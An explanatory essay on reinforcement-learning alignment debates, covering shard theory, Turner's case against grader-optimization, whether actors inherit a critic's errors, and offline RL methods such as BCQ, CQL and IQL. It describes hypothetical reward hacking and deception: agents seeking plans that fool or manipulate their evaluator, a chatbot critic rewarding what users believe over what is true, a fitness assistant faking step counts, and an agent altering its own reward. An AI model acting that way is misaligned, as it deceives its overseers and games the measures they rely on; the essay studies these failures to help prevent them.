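Shard theory applies the same idea to values in general. In this theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions, called a shard, that becomes active in certain situations. For example, an agent that values diamonds might tend to adjust a plan whenever a small change would yield more diamonds. An agent has many shards, and its behaviour results from whichever ones are active.

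Filan (2023) interviewed Quintin Pope, a shard theory researcher, about how people form values over their lifetimes and what this might mean for deep learning. The interview contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The first kind of agent would look for the state with the highest score, while the second would respond to what is in front of it. If the delivery robot were the second kind and got onto the roof, it would react to whatever resembled its training, such as a doorway or a person holding out a parcel.

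On this account, a value does not have to be exact to be useful. The objector, who argues along the lines of shard theory, imagines an agent that has learned to want diamonds but can't tell them from "liemonds", made-up objects that are much easier to produce. Because the agent could make so many liemonds, its critic would score a liemond factory many times higher than any real supply of diamonds. The answerer expects a capable agent to discover this and build the factory.

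The objector doubts that an agent that wants diamonds would look for ways to make liemonds, because making them takes a different process from making diamonds. The agent will study geology or visit jewellers, and what it learns there will lead it to diamonds. It would gladly accept a liemond if offered one, but accepting one is different from looking for ways to make them. Each real diamond the agent obtains also strengthens the methods that led to it, so later searches should turn up more real diamonds.

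This depends on how much the two searches have in common. A jeweller is unlikely to mention liemonds, but an agent that researches cheaper ways to make diamonds might well come across them. It then couldn't tell that it had gone wrong, since by assumption its concept of a diamond includes liemonds too.

### Agents that aim at an evaluation

Turner's case against grader-optimization concerns agents that aim to find plans an evaluator scores highly. He illustrates it with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy comes to care about both. In another, he has an accurate mental model of his mother and looks for the plan that this model would rate highest.

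In the second version, the boy benefits from any flaw in his model of his mother. By his standard, a plan that would confuse or manipulate her into giving an enormous rating is better than a year of honest work. The boy who cares about hard work has no use for such a plan, because fooling that model gets no work done. Turner concludes that an agent that aims at good evaluations of diamonds does not even approximately want diamonds, and makes them only as long as that earns good evaluations.

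The evaluator in such a design must not badly overrate any plan the agent might find. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. If the evaluator badly overrates only one in a billion, that still leaves 100 billion overrated plans, and the agent is looking for exactly these. One part of the system is therefore searching for the errors that another part is trying to avoid. Turner considers this a wasteful way to build an agent, even from the agent's own point of view, since a sensible agent would avoid thoughts likely to mislead it.

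He does not object to planning or to evaluating plans. A person who thinks of three ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that feels best is using an evaluation to get a good afternoon. A grader-optimizer would keep searching for the plan that produced the strongest feeling, regardless of how the afternoon turned out. By this definition, having an actor trained by a critic is not enough to make ActorCriticBot a grader-optimizer. It would become one if its actor had learned to seek high scores for their own sake. The answerer considers this more likely than the objector does, because the gradients that train the actor carry information about the critic's errors.

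### What the view concedes

This view does not imply that the actor's goals are good. The objector says explicitly that the argument does not solve the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, and uses it only to dispute the claim that a solution must withstand an agent searching for its flaws. An actor can ignore all of the critic's mistakes about unfamiliar states and still have learned the wrong thing in familiar ones. For example, if trainers reward an agent for showing them pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures.

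So8res, a forum writer, objects to Turner's proposal for training an agent to want diamonds. He expects the agent to end up with an assortment of goals that merely correlated with diamonds in training, and the best way to satisfy them would probably be to fill the universe with something other than diamond. If he is right, the training would fail even if the agent ignored its critic's scores for states it had never visited.

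The view also has an exception for rewards the agent finds by accident. If an agent presses its own reward button while exploring, training will make it more likely to press it again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of the agent's reach until it can understand what pressing it would do. He says he has not analysed agents that start as pretrained language models, which already have many concepts, including reward, before reinforcement learning begins.

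The largest concession is about agents that search over scores when they make decisions. The answerer describes a design called ThermodynamicBot, which considers possible futures h and picks one with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T), with the sum over all possible futures h′.

U(h) is the score of a future, and the smaller T is, the more strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose there are three possible futures. Two involve honest work and score 5 and 4, and the third involves counterfeiting and scores 100. Even with T as high as 10, the agent picks counterfeiting more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not it ever did so in training. The objector agrees that the scores in this design would have to be adversarially robust, but doesn't expect capable agents to work this way, because considering every possible future would take far too much computation and would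 expose the agent to all of its own mistakes. The answerer replies that the structure of some world models allows the calculation to be done efficiently, without listing the futures one by one.

The objector does expect agents to compare some plans, but these plans come from a source trained on what worked before. The objector's analogy is drawing 10,000 pictures from a network trained to generate faces and keeping the five that a face detector scores highest. Some meaningless patterns would score even higher, but the generator hardly ever produces them, so the five pictures will almost certainly show faces. The answerer agrees with this prediction, but only while the selection is too weak to make the generator produce a misleading picture.

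## The case that a critic's errors reach the actor anyway

An actor learns from its critic's scores throughout training, whereas the network that draws faces learns from photographs and never sees the face detector's scores. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be*, the answerer argues that the critic's mistakes therefore affect what the actor learns. The answerer expects a network rewarded for proposing high-scoring plans to learn to propose the ones the critic overrates.

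### Blue diamonds

The answerer's example is a critic that overrates blue diamonds. During training, the updates push the actor harder towards blue diamonds than towards white ones. Later the agent enters a new room with a bucket of blue paint. The answerer thinks the actor might well paint its diamonds blue, provided it is intelligent and flexible enough.

The preference gets into the actor through the temporal-difference error. Suppose the agent stands between a white diamond and a blue one, takes each half the time, and will get the same reward later for either. The critic correctly values holding the white diamond at 5 but values holding the blue one at 8. With a discount of 0.99, it values the present state at about 6.4. The temporal-difference error is then about +1.5 for taking the blue diamond and −1.5 for taking the white one, so training makes the actor more likely to take the blue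 one.

The actor's preference can persist after the critic corrects its mistake. If the critic later learns that blue diamonds are also worth 5, neither choice has an advantage over the other, so on average the actor's updates don't reverse the preference. An actor that by then takes the blue diamond nine times in ten may continue to do so.

This is consistent with the policy gradient. The agent has never painted a diamond, so no update has used the critic's score for a painted diamond. The critic's error reached the actor through blue diamonds that the agent did pick up, so the ActorCriticBot argument doesn't rule it out.

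Painting a diamond takes a further step, however, because an actor that only reaches for blue stones would have no use for the bucket. The actor must treat blueness as something to bring about, by means it has never used before. The answerer's condition about intelligence and flexibility covers this step, but the arithmetic doesn't. Whether the actor would take it depends on how the actor generalizes, as does the opposing claim that the actor learned to care only about signs that a task was under way.

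Whether the critic's error affects the delivery robot's actor depends largely on why the roof scores 4,000. If the critic overrates bright places, it has probably slightly overrated the sunnier corridors, and the actor may have learned to prefer them. A robot with that preference might go up a bright staircase. But if the score comes from some feature that never varied in the corridors, the critic's feedback did not train the actor to prefer that feature.

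### How much the critic passes on

The answerer compares ActorCriticBot with PolicyGradientBot, which learns from rewards without a critic. PolicyGradientBot may still learn the wrong thing, but it needs far more experience to learn anything. The answerer sees a "huge gulf" between the two because a critic's gradients carry much more information, including about the critic's weaknesses. The objector says it makes almost no difference whether the feedback comes from rewards, a critic or examples to imitate.

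The difference is larger than the objector allows, at least for some algorithms. A sampled update gives the actor a single number, the advantage, while a pathwise update gives an actor that controls a seven-joint robot arm seven slopes, one for each joint. The answerer's description, gradients flowing backwards from the value function into the actor, fits pathwise updates best. PPO can also teach the actor to prefer blue diamonds, but only through diamonds the agent has reached.

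The answerer also says that ActorCriticBot approximates an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option, and would become one if training minimized its loss. That seems too strong, because the loss covers only the states that occur in training. An actor could have the lowest possible loss in the corridors and still do anything on the roof.

### Would the errors cancel?

The answerer accepts that the actor will copy the critic imperfectly and will never propose some of the plans the critic overrates. But for the agent to be safe, it would have to miss every harmful one, and the answerer asks why anyone should expect to be so lucky. Suppose there are 1,000 such plans and the actor has a 99 per cent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of them is

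0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. The answerer compares this to looking for needles in a haystack. Even if training removes 995 of 1,000 needles, a good optimizer is still looking for the other five.

The objector in effect denies that the critic's errors are independent of which plans the agent considers. If the agent's plans come from a source that learned from past successes, the plans it fails to consider are mostly the ones the critic gets wrong, and not by chance. This is a good reply for an agent that stays close to what it knows.

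This argument is less convincing for an inventive agent. The answerer points out that Nikola Tesla had never seen a three-phase motor before he invented one. He knew enough about electricity to work out that it was possible, and an agent could similarly work out new ways to get a high score. The answerer also describes a person who values saving lives and decides to help people freeze their heads, so that someone can later upload their minds to a pleasant simulation. Everything that taught this person to value lives involved living people with bodies and genes, yet the value extends to computer programs. The example shows that a value can lead someone to act far outside the experience that formed it, but not that a critic's score can do so, since the person may simply see the uploaded people as alive.

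Turner advises leaving large parts of the space of plans unsearched. The answerer doesn't find this very helpful. If designers knew which plans to exclude, they would have solved much of the problem already, and the plans an agent skips to save time aren't necessarily the dangerous ones.

The answerer doubts that training will teach the actor to avoid such plans. Suppose the actor finds a new flaw in the critic every 100 training steps, and people's negative ratings take 50 steps to correct it. Until then, the high score strengthens the actor's habit of trying strange tricks. After the correction, that flaw no longer reinforces the habit, but the habit isn't punished either, because the ratings change the critic rather than the actor. Then the actor finds another flaw. The objector replies that habits that produce real diamonds gain strength all the time, so a habit with no net gain will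 steadily lose influence. Who is right depends partly on the algorithm. If the advantage includes several steps of real reward, a bad outcome can also count against the choice that led to it.

They also disagree about where the agent gets its aims. The objector imagines a general planning routine that works on whatever goal the agent gives it, such as finding a route to a bar. The routine would look for high critic scores only if the agent gave it that goal, and the agent has no particular reason to do so. The answerer agrees that an agent busy earning money for a task won't switch to counterfeiting halfway through. But some part of the agent chooses the goals, and a critic's errors could affect that choice.

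### Agents that plan with a critic

The blue-diamond argument depends on the actor absorbing the critic's preferences. Many model-based designs don't need this step, because they search at decision time and use the critic in every choice.

Some alignment researchers conclude that the critic's scores are, in effect, the goals of such an agent. The agent carries out the highest-scoring plan it considers, and its other parts help it find such plans. Making the agent safe then largely means making the critic give high scores to outcomes people want and low scores to the rest.

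This may appear to work well in training, because the critic learns to predict reward and the agent looks for plans with high predicted reward, so it earns a lot of reward in situations like those it trained in. The difficulty comes with what these researchers call the distributional leap, the step from situations where a failure would do limited harm to ones where it could be catastrophic, for example because the agent has become able to take over the world. Nobody can safely test the agent after the leap. Its behaviour there depends on how the critic's scores generalize, and many different critics would have led to the same reward in training.

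In one example, a chatbot's actor proposes a reply, its model predicts the user's reaction, and its critic reads the model's internal signals to predict the user's rating. At first, the critic might only check whether the model predicts that the user will write "great". With more training, it could learn to compare the reply with what the model represents as true and lower the score if they differ, which would be a kind of honesty. But the model also represents what the user believes, and comparing the reply with that predicts the rating better.

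Suppose users approve of every statement they believe and disapprove of the rest. Of 1,000 statements, 900 are true and users believe them, 40 are true but users doubt them, 50 are false but users believe them, and 10 are false and users doubt them. A critic that predicts approval only for true statements is right 910 times, while one that predicts approval only for statements users believe is right all 1,000 times. Since the second rule is about as simple as the first, training will tend to favour it. The two rules disagree on only 90 statements here, but the difference matters much more if the chatbot later gets good at changing what people believe.

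The chatbot critic's prediction is correct, unlike the roof's score of 4,000, but it predicts approval, which isn't what the designers wanted. A model-based agent can have both problems, and evidence about one doesn't show how common the other is. In the worse cases, these researchers expect the critic to learn a messy collection of patterns that no human concept describes, and they expect its highest-scoring outcome to look bizarre to people.

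The world determines what a good model looks like, but the critic learns to predict reward, and it can combine accurate concepts into a bad measure of what people want. This may weaken the hopeful reply that capable systems will learn many of the same concepts as people because the world contains the same natural groupings, such as trees, for everyone. Still, the critic has to work with the model's concepts, which should make some measures easier to learn than others.

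Proponents of this argument acknowledge that it assumes the critic starts from nothing. Language models mostly lack a clean division into actor, model and critic, and their training starts from human text, which probably accounts for much of their good behaviour. It is uncertain how long that influence will last as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training.

The critic's scores also might not remain the agent's goals. A critic might learn to give high scores to abstract, goal-directed thinking because such thinking has led to good results, even though it can't interpret most of the individual thoughts. The agent could then use that thinking to arrive at goals more precise than anything the critic measures. It might still be dangerous, but you could no longer infer its goals from the critic's scores.

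### Learning from experience

The model-based argument has an optimistic version for agents that never stop learning, because trying an overrated plan corrects its score. A robot that went up to the roof and found nobody to deliver to would come back down with a better critic.

This correction fails in two cases. An agent may take an action that can't be undone, such as driving off the edge of the roof or, for a more capable agent, changing its own reward function. Or it may avoid a state that it underrates and never find out that it was wrong. Reward also doesn't settle some questions. Someone can conclude that only people of flesh and blood matter, or that minds running on computers matter just as much, and everyday experience may never reward one conclusion over the other.

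Correcting the critic also makes the agent better at finding reward that its designers didn't intend. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward depends on its user's heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. The assistant could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A high critic score for this plan would be accurate, since the plan does bring reward, and trying it would confirm the score.

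A follower of Turner might expect the assistant's early training to keep the critic's errors from reaching it. While the assistant was weak, it earned reward by encouraging people to exercise, so it might have come to value exercise. The opposing view is that a powerful learner explores too widely to stay with its first habits. A chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad still learns to sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. People 100,000 years ago had no video games or ice cream, but their descendants found these and many other unlikely ways to trigger the brain's innate rewards.

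These comparisons show that early habits don't permanently limit what a learner can find. But a chess program has no values to protect by avoiding a reward, so the comparisons are weaker evidence about an agent that understands a new source of reward in advance and doesn't want to pursue it. Turner has this kind of agent in mind when he discusses the reward button.

### Does instilling values avoid the problem?

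Turner would rather have an agent that wants diamonds than one that wants an evaluator to approve its plans for making them. His opponents object that both designs have the same problem. If the first agent's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the designer's, it may fill a warehouse with things the designer would reject, and the second agent may do the same if the evaluator's idea is slightly different. The first agent believes it has found a clever way to make diamonds, so it has no internal conflict, but it is still in conflict with the designer.

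One opponent suspected that Turner really objected to simple, fixed evaluators that have to judge an enormous range of plans. An evaluator that compares each plan with a billion graded examples could lose a few of them and still work about as well. Turner replied that they only seemed to disagree because he had written unclearly. In December 2022 he added a clarification that his case against grader-optimization doesn't apply to every agent that uses an evaluator.

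Turner says that an agent with bad direct values would kill people, and that he has no method for getting the benefits of search without its risks. He claims that aiming at an evaluator creates an extra problem, because the agent then works against itself.

Another opponent questions whether this problem exists from the agent's own point of view. An agent whose only standard is the evaluation has no basis for judging a high evaluation to be a mistake, so it isn't working against itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal it receives from outside, wouldn't achieve its goal any better by giving up that signal. A defender of Turner's position conceded this point.

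The same opponent argues that an agent with direct values could also end up looking for errors in its own standard. Suppose it runs a vast number of diamond factories and finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones. Even a saving of 0.001 per cent would be worth a lot, so the agent tries to work out whether the impure stones still count as diamonds. The defender replies that an agent that wants diamonds also wants to keep its idea of a diamond from drifting. It might accept stones 99.9 per cent pure, but only after finding a way to stop itself from lowering the limit again.

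The opponent answers that someone who only wants to believe he has made diamonds can be careful too. Before putting electrodes in his brain to produce the belief, he might study neuroscience to make sure that he would still be the one who had it. He can pursue this strange goal consistently. The opponent therefore thinks the comparison should include the designers, who try to give the agent an accurate standard while the agent looks for easy ways to satisfy whatever standard it has. This happens under both designs.

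The defender still sees a difference. An agent that wants high evaluations has a reason to search the evaluator for weaknesses, much as an attacker reads a program's code to find a way to crash it, while an agent with a slightly wrong idea of a diamond has no reason to make that idea worse and no special reason to prefer the stones its designers would reject. This problem adds to the ordinary difficulty that training can produce the wrong evaluator or the wrong actor.

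One advantage of aiming an agent at an evaluator is that designers don't have to decide everything in advance. If they don't know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, the evaluator can favour plans that help them decide, and they can change the agent's behaviour later by changing the evaluator. The defender agrees that this is useful but says that direct values don't need an exact definition either. Researchers have used human ratings to train a simulated agent to do a backflip without defining one. On the defender's account, that agent learned to do backflips, and the ratings were only used to teach it.

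Turner's opponents have shown that instilling values still requires getting them right, which Turner accepts. They haven't shown that an agent with direct values would seek out its critic's errors. A delivery robot with a poor idea of what counts as a delivery might leave parcels in the wrong rooms without trying to get the 4,000. The opponent who pressed the point hardest says only that it is unclear which design is better, not that the two are equivalent.

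### Four questions

The two views part on four questions, and the answers can differ from one kind of agent to another.

1. Does training use the critic's scores outside the data? The ActorCriticBot argument assumes that it doesn't. Bootstrapped targets with untried actions and pathwise updates both can, so the assumption may hold for unfamiliar states and fail for unfamiliar actions.

2. What happens on a first visit? When an agent reaches an overrated state by accident, the score may strengthen whatever led there, or the missing reward may correct the critic before much harm is done.

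3. Does the actor inherit the critic's preferences? The blue-diamond argument predicts that it does. This is hard to test, because an actor and a critic that trained in the same places may make the same mistake without either having learned it from the other.

4. Does the agent search for high scores when it acts? Both sides agree that an agent like ThermodynamicBot would exploit its critic's errors. They disagree about whether capable agents will search in that way, and about how far a source of plans that learned from past successes would keep them away from the errors.

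## Whether training consults the critic outside its data

For most algorithms, the update rule determines whether training consults the critic outside its data, because it specifies every state and action for which training needs a score.

| Algorithm | Scores in the critic's targets | Scores in the actor's updates |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a state-value critic | States the agent reached | States the agent reached |
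| Q-learning | Every action in the next state of a recorded step | No separate actor |
| DDPG | The actor's proposed action in the next state of a recorded step | The actor's proposed action in a recorded state |

The ActorCriticBot argument applies exactly to PPO. Suppose you trained the delivery robot twice with the same random numbers, the second time adding a line of code that only changed the roof's score from 4,000 to −4,000. The two actors would have identical weights until the robot first reached the roof.

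The argument fails for untried actions in Q-learning, because their scores can set the maximum in the critic's targets.

### Climbing the critic's slope

An agent with three possible turns can compare their scores one by one. A robot arm can set each joint to any of infinitely many positions, so finding the highest-scoring action for every update would take too long. DDPG trains an actor to find it instead. Training changes the actor's weights θ to raise the critic's average score for the actor's own proposals, and the chain rule gives the direction of the change:

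∇ E[ Q(s, π(s)) ] = E[ ∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], with a = π(s) and s drawn from the recorded states.

Here π(s) is the one action the actor proposes in state s. The slope ∇ₐQ(s, a) shows how the critic's score changes when the action changes slightly, and ∇π(s) shows how the action changes when the weights θ change slightly. The formula contains no rewards or recorded actions, so they affect the actor only through the critic.

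Suppose that in some state the possible actions run from 0 to 1 and the true value of action a is

1 − |2a − 1|,

which rises from 0 at a = 0 to 1 at a = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at a = 1. The data cover only the actions from 0 to 0.5, where the true value equals 2a. A critic that learns the function 2a fits these data perfectly, so its training loss gives no sign of trouble. Its slope is 2 everywhere, including the half of the range with no data.

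If each update moves the action by 0.1, an actor that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.5 in two updates, and both raise the true value. Five more updates take it to 1, each raising the critic's score by 0.2 and lowering the true value by 0.2. At 1, the critic predicts a value of 2, but the true value is 0. If the recorded actions are spread evenly over their range, they are worth 0.5 on average, so the actor has become worse than the behaviour it learned from, even though the best possible action was in the data.

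The mistake also enters the critic's own targets. If a recorded step leads to this state without reward, its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, but the correct value under the best possible behaviour is 0.99.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well DDPG works when the agent can't try the actions it proposes. Using simulated robots that run or hop, they trained a new DDPG agent on steps recorded by another DDPG agent. In one condition, the data were the 1 million steps that the first agent had experienced during its training, with a lot of random noise (scale 0.5) added to its actions to make the data diverse. The new agent still performed far worse than the first, and its critic overestimated its returns. They measured the overestimate by starting from 100 recorded state-action pairs, letting the new agent's current policy finish each run, and comparing the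 actual returns with the critic's estimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues also trained two agents side by side for 1 million steps. Both used DDPG and learned from the same growing store of data, but only one of them acted in the simulator. They stress in their conference slides that this was the only difference in the training. The agent that acted did noticeably better, and the other agent's value estimates were consistently higher. The two had started from slightly different networks, so they came to prefer slightly different actions, and only the agent that acted observed the results of the actions it preferred.

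The worst results came from expert data. An expert agent recorded 1 million steps without noise, and a new DDPG agent trained on them learned no meaningful behaviour while its value estimates diverged. An expert does nearly the same thing every time it is in a given state, so the critic has no evidence about any other action there. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern with SAC on expert data for the running robot in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. The agent's returns were negative, but even the logarithms of its value estimates were large and positive. (A natural logarithm of 10 corresponds to an estimate of about 22,000.) More expert data did not close the gap between estimates and returns, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

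By contrast, DDPG did well on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, when trained on only 5,000 steps of random actions. These tasks have few possible situations, and random behaviour covers most of them. A dataset's coverage seems to matter more than its size in protecting the actor.

These experiments support the view that a critic's errors affect what the actor learns. But they concern agents that can't correct their mistakes by acting, and the errors are in the critic's scores for unfamiliar actions. The agent that did act learned much better, even though it used the same algorithm and its updates also included untested scores.

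### Actions at the edge of the range

In DDPG, untried actions affect both the critic's targets and the actor's updates, so a failed run does not show which of them caused the failure. The measurements in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* separate the two effects. The critic learned only from recorded actions, and its target for each step used the action that the data-gathering agent took next, so no untried action entered the targets. An actor then learned to maximize the finished critic's score.

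The actor still moved outside the data, and its actions were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. An actor that follows the slope of an ordinary critic is enough to produce this, even without inflated targets.

The geometry explains why the edge is so common. Unfamiliar actions can lie in gaps between recorded actions or beyond all of them. In a gap, the data on both sides hold the critic's estimates in place, but beyond the data a ReLU critic tends to continue in a straight line, as an earlier section described. The highest point of a sloping plane over a box is always on the box's boundary. For instance, if two joints each accept commands from −1 to 1 and the critic computes

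Q = 5 + 0.1a₁ − 0.2a₂,

the best-scoring action is (1, −1), a corner. This would be just as true if the slopes were a thousand times smaller. With more joints, there are more directions in which the score can rise beyond the data, and a rise in one of them is enough to move the actor.

However, an action at the edge isn't necessarily bad, since full throttle is sometimes the right choice. The finding shows only that the actor chooses actions for which the critic has little or no evidence. The returns in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments show that this can do serious harm.

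### Staying near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) limits the actions an agent can consider. A generative network learns to produce actions like the recorded ones for each state. The agent draws ten actions from this network, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ in any direction, and the agent takes the one with the highest critic score. The critic's targets use actions chosen in the same way.

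In the example with actions from 0 to 1, a generator trained on the data would produce actions up to 0.5. With Φ = 0.05, the agent could choose actions only up to 0.55, where the critic predicts 1.1 and the true value is 0.9. The critic is still as wrong about a = 1, but training no longer uses that score to update the actor or compute the targets.

The number of draws and the size of Φ determine how much the critic's scores matter. With one draw and Φ = 0, the agent imitates the data. With unlimited draws and a Φ as large as the whole action range, it becomes Q-learning. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on the expert data, performance clearly dropped and the value estimates became less stable. Because the data and the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the actor's greater access to untested scores caused the change.

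BCQ matched or outperformed the data-gathering agent in every condition tested. In the hardest, the agents learned from only 100,000 steps by an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and added noise to its other actions. DDPG and plain imitation did poorly on these data, but BCQ did much better than the noisy expert.

The design resembles the one the objector described in the LessWrong discussion, where a source that learned from past behaviour proposes plans and a score selects among them. BCQ's success supports the claim that such a source can keep an agent away from its critic's errors. The results with a larger Φ support the answerer's qualification that this works only while the selection can't push the plans too far from what the source learned.

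Kumar and colleagues think BCQ's restriction is too tight because it tends to make the actor choose each action about as often as it appears in the data. If the agent that gathered the data acted almost at random, an actor that has to resemble it will too. Their method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), tries to restrict the actor to actions with a reasonable probability in the data, but lets it choose freely among them. In the example, an actor that had to copy the even spread from 0 to 0.5 would earn 0.5 on average. BEAR's rule would let it choose 0.5 every time and earn 1.

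Since the true probabilities are unknown, BEAR compares a sample of the actor's proposals with a sample of recorded actions and penalizes the actor when they differ too much. It also takes the lowest score from several critics. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a grid where the agent must walk from the top left corner to the bottom left, but the agent that produced the data mostly walked to the bottom right. If the critic's targets can use any action, large errors spread from rarely visited squares to the rest of the grid. If the targets use only the old agent's policy, the errors are small, but the critic evaluates behaviour that leads to the wrong corner. Restricting the targets to actions that were reasonably common in the data gives the best balance.

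### Lowering unfamiliar scores

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the actor free and changes the critic instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual squared error:

L = α ( E[ Q(s, a) ] with a from μ − E[ Q(s, a) ] with a from the data ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ].

All the states come from the data, and so do the actions in the squared error. The penalty lowers the scores of actions drawn from the distribution μ, and α sets the penalty's strength. In a common version of CQL, μ favours actions with high scores, so the penalty acts mainly on actions the actor would otherwise learn to choose. The second term raises the scores of recorded actions.

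For a critic that stores its scores in a table, minimizing this loss with a fixed target gives

Q(s, a) = y − α ( μ(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1 ),

where β(a | s) is the frequency of the action in the data. Suppose that at some junction the robot turned left nine times out of ten, both turns are worth 5, and μ gives the right turn a probability of 0.9. With α = 0.1, the score for turning left rises to about 5.09 and the score for turning right falls to 4.2. An actor that also turns right 90 per cent of the time then has an expected score of about 4.29 instead of the correct 5.

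So CQL can overrate common actions, as it does with the left turn. Kumar and colleagues prove that the actor's average score in each state is at most its true value if α is large enough and μ matches the actor. For an action that nobody took, β is 0 and no recorded outcome offsets the penalty. In a network, shared weights limit how far the score can fall without worsening the fit to the data.

Kumar and colleagues report that CQL, which lowers the scores of untried actions, often achieved returns two to five times those of earlier offline methods, especially on data from a mixture of sources. This is further evidence that actors had been following scores with no support in the data. However, CQL also changes the scores of recorded actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lowering scores for untried ones.

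CQL penalizes untried actions without information about whether they are good. *Offline-to-online Reinforcement Learning for Image-based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations* (2024) describes a later version that penalizes such an action only if its score exceeds the value of the behaviour in the data. In the example, that value is 0.5, so the penalty on a = 1 would stop once the action's score had fallen from 2 to 0.5. That score is still too high, but it is below the best recorded action's score of 1.

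### Using only recorded actions

An algorithm can also avoid untried actions altogether. The simplest way is to estimate the value of the data-gathering agent's own behaviour and then favour the recorded actions that did better than average. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) report in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that this works well on simple movement tasks but very poorly in mazes where the agent has to combine parts of different runs. For example, the delivery robot's data might contain one run from the mailroom to the lift and another from the lift to an office, but none that goes all the way. To score the first run as useful, the critic must value the lift by the best the robot can do from there rather than by what it usually did.

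Q-learning gets this value by taking a maximum over all actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) approximates the maximum over recorded actions, with a state-value critic that minimizes

E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V(s) becomes the average score of the recorded actions. If τ is 0.9, an action that scores above V(s) counts nine times as much as one that scores the same distance below it, which pulls V(s) towards the scores of the best recorded actions.

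In the running example, the recorded actions have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

τ (1 − V)² = (1 − τ) V².

The solution is V = 0.5 when τ = 0.5, about 0.60 when τ = 0.7, 0.75 when τ = 0.9, and about 0.91 when τ = 0.99. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical setting. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best recorded value, 1, but never exceeds it. The critic's score of 2 for a = 1 does not affect V, because the loss contains only recorded actions.

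IQL then trains the action-value critic on the target r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. This averages over the states an action may lead to, so τ affects only the choice among actions. If the same action sometimes leads to a good state and sometimes to a bad one, giving extra weight to high outcomes would overestimate the action's value.

The actor learns by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Here β controls how strongly the scores matter and is not a frequency as in CQL. With β = 10, the action 0.5 has about 148 times the weight of the action 0.25. An actor that outputs the weighted average would choose about 0.45, which is worth 0.9. Like PPO, IQL updates the actor using only actions that somebody took, but it relies on the critic's estimate of how they turned out.

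The trained actor can still take actions that aren't in the data. Suppose half the recorded runs steer left around a pillar and half steer right, and the actor can output only one action. The weighted average of the recorded actions may be to drive straight at the pillar. The critic's score for driving straight plays no part in this error. It comes from how the actor generalizes, as it did when the actor picked up the counterfeit notes in the earlier example.

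Kostrikov and colleagues report that IQL did much better than earlier methods in the mazes. In these tasks, combining actions already in the data was enough for a large improvement. This weakens one argument that the critic's errors must reach the actor, namely that an agent can improve on its data only by relying on scores for actions the data doesn't contain.

Training avoids consulting the critic outside its data only if every step does. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that one can train the critic with IQL and then the actor with a DDPG-style loss, plus a term that keeps it close to the data. The actor then follows the critic's slope, and only the extra term discourages it from choosing actions outside the data.

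An example by Fujimoto and colleagues shows how an agent can go wrong even when every recorded action has the correct score. There are two states and two actions, A and B. The data contain the best behaviour, which is to take B in the first state for a reward of 1 and then A in the second state to return to the first. With a discount of 0.99, the correct scores are about 50.25 for B in the first state and 49.75 for A in the second. The learning method has only one example of each action, so it gives B a score of 50.25 in both states and A a score of 49.75 in both. An agent that picks the higher score therefore wrongly takes B in the second state too. The data include both B and the second state, but never B taken in the second state.

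### Unfamiliar states

All of these problems occur in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues note that the critic's targets in offline training need scores for unfamiliar actions but not for unfamiliar states, so they restrict CQL's penalty to recorded states. They also note that the agent may meet unfamiliar states once it is running. If the robot's critic scores the roof at 4,000, CQL does not correct that score.

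This supports the view that actors ignore such scores. Overrating the roof does not teach the actor to go there in the way that overrating an action teaches it to take that action. This holds even with pathwise updates, because they follow the critic's slope with respect to the action and leave the state fixed. If the critic overrates driving up the stairs, the actor would learn to do it, but that score is for an action in a familiar state. The critic could overrate that action without scoring the roof at 4,000, and vice versa.

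There are two exceptions. The first is a recording that stops just as the robot rolls onto the roof. The roof is then the next state of the last step, so that step's target includes the roof's discounted score, about 0.99 × 4,000 = 3,960, although no later step shows the roof's true value. Fujimoto and colleagues call a dataset coherent if it has no such final steps, and complete runs satisfy this condition. The second exception is model-based training, in which the actor learns from steps generated by a learned model of the environment, typically several in sequence. If one of these steps puts the robot on the roof, training may use the roof's score even though the robot has never been there.

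Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution), study how agents get into unfamiliar states after offline training. They give three causes. The actor may take an untried action that leads to a state outside the data. Chance may give the agent an unusual starting point or give a familiar action an unusual result. Something outside the agent may also disturb it, such as wind or a person pushing the robot. The agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar state is uncontrolled because training never adjusted the actor there.

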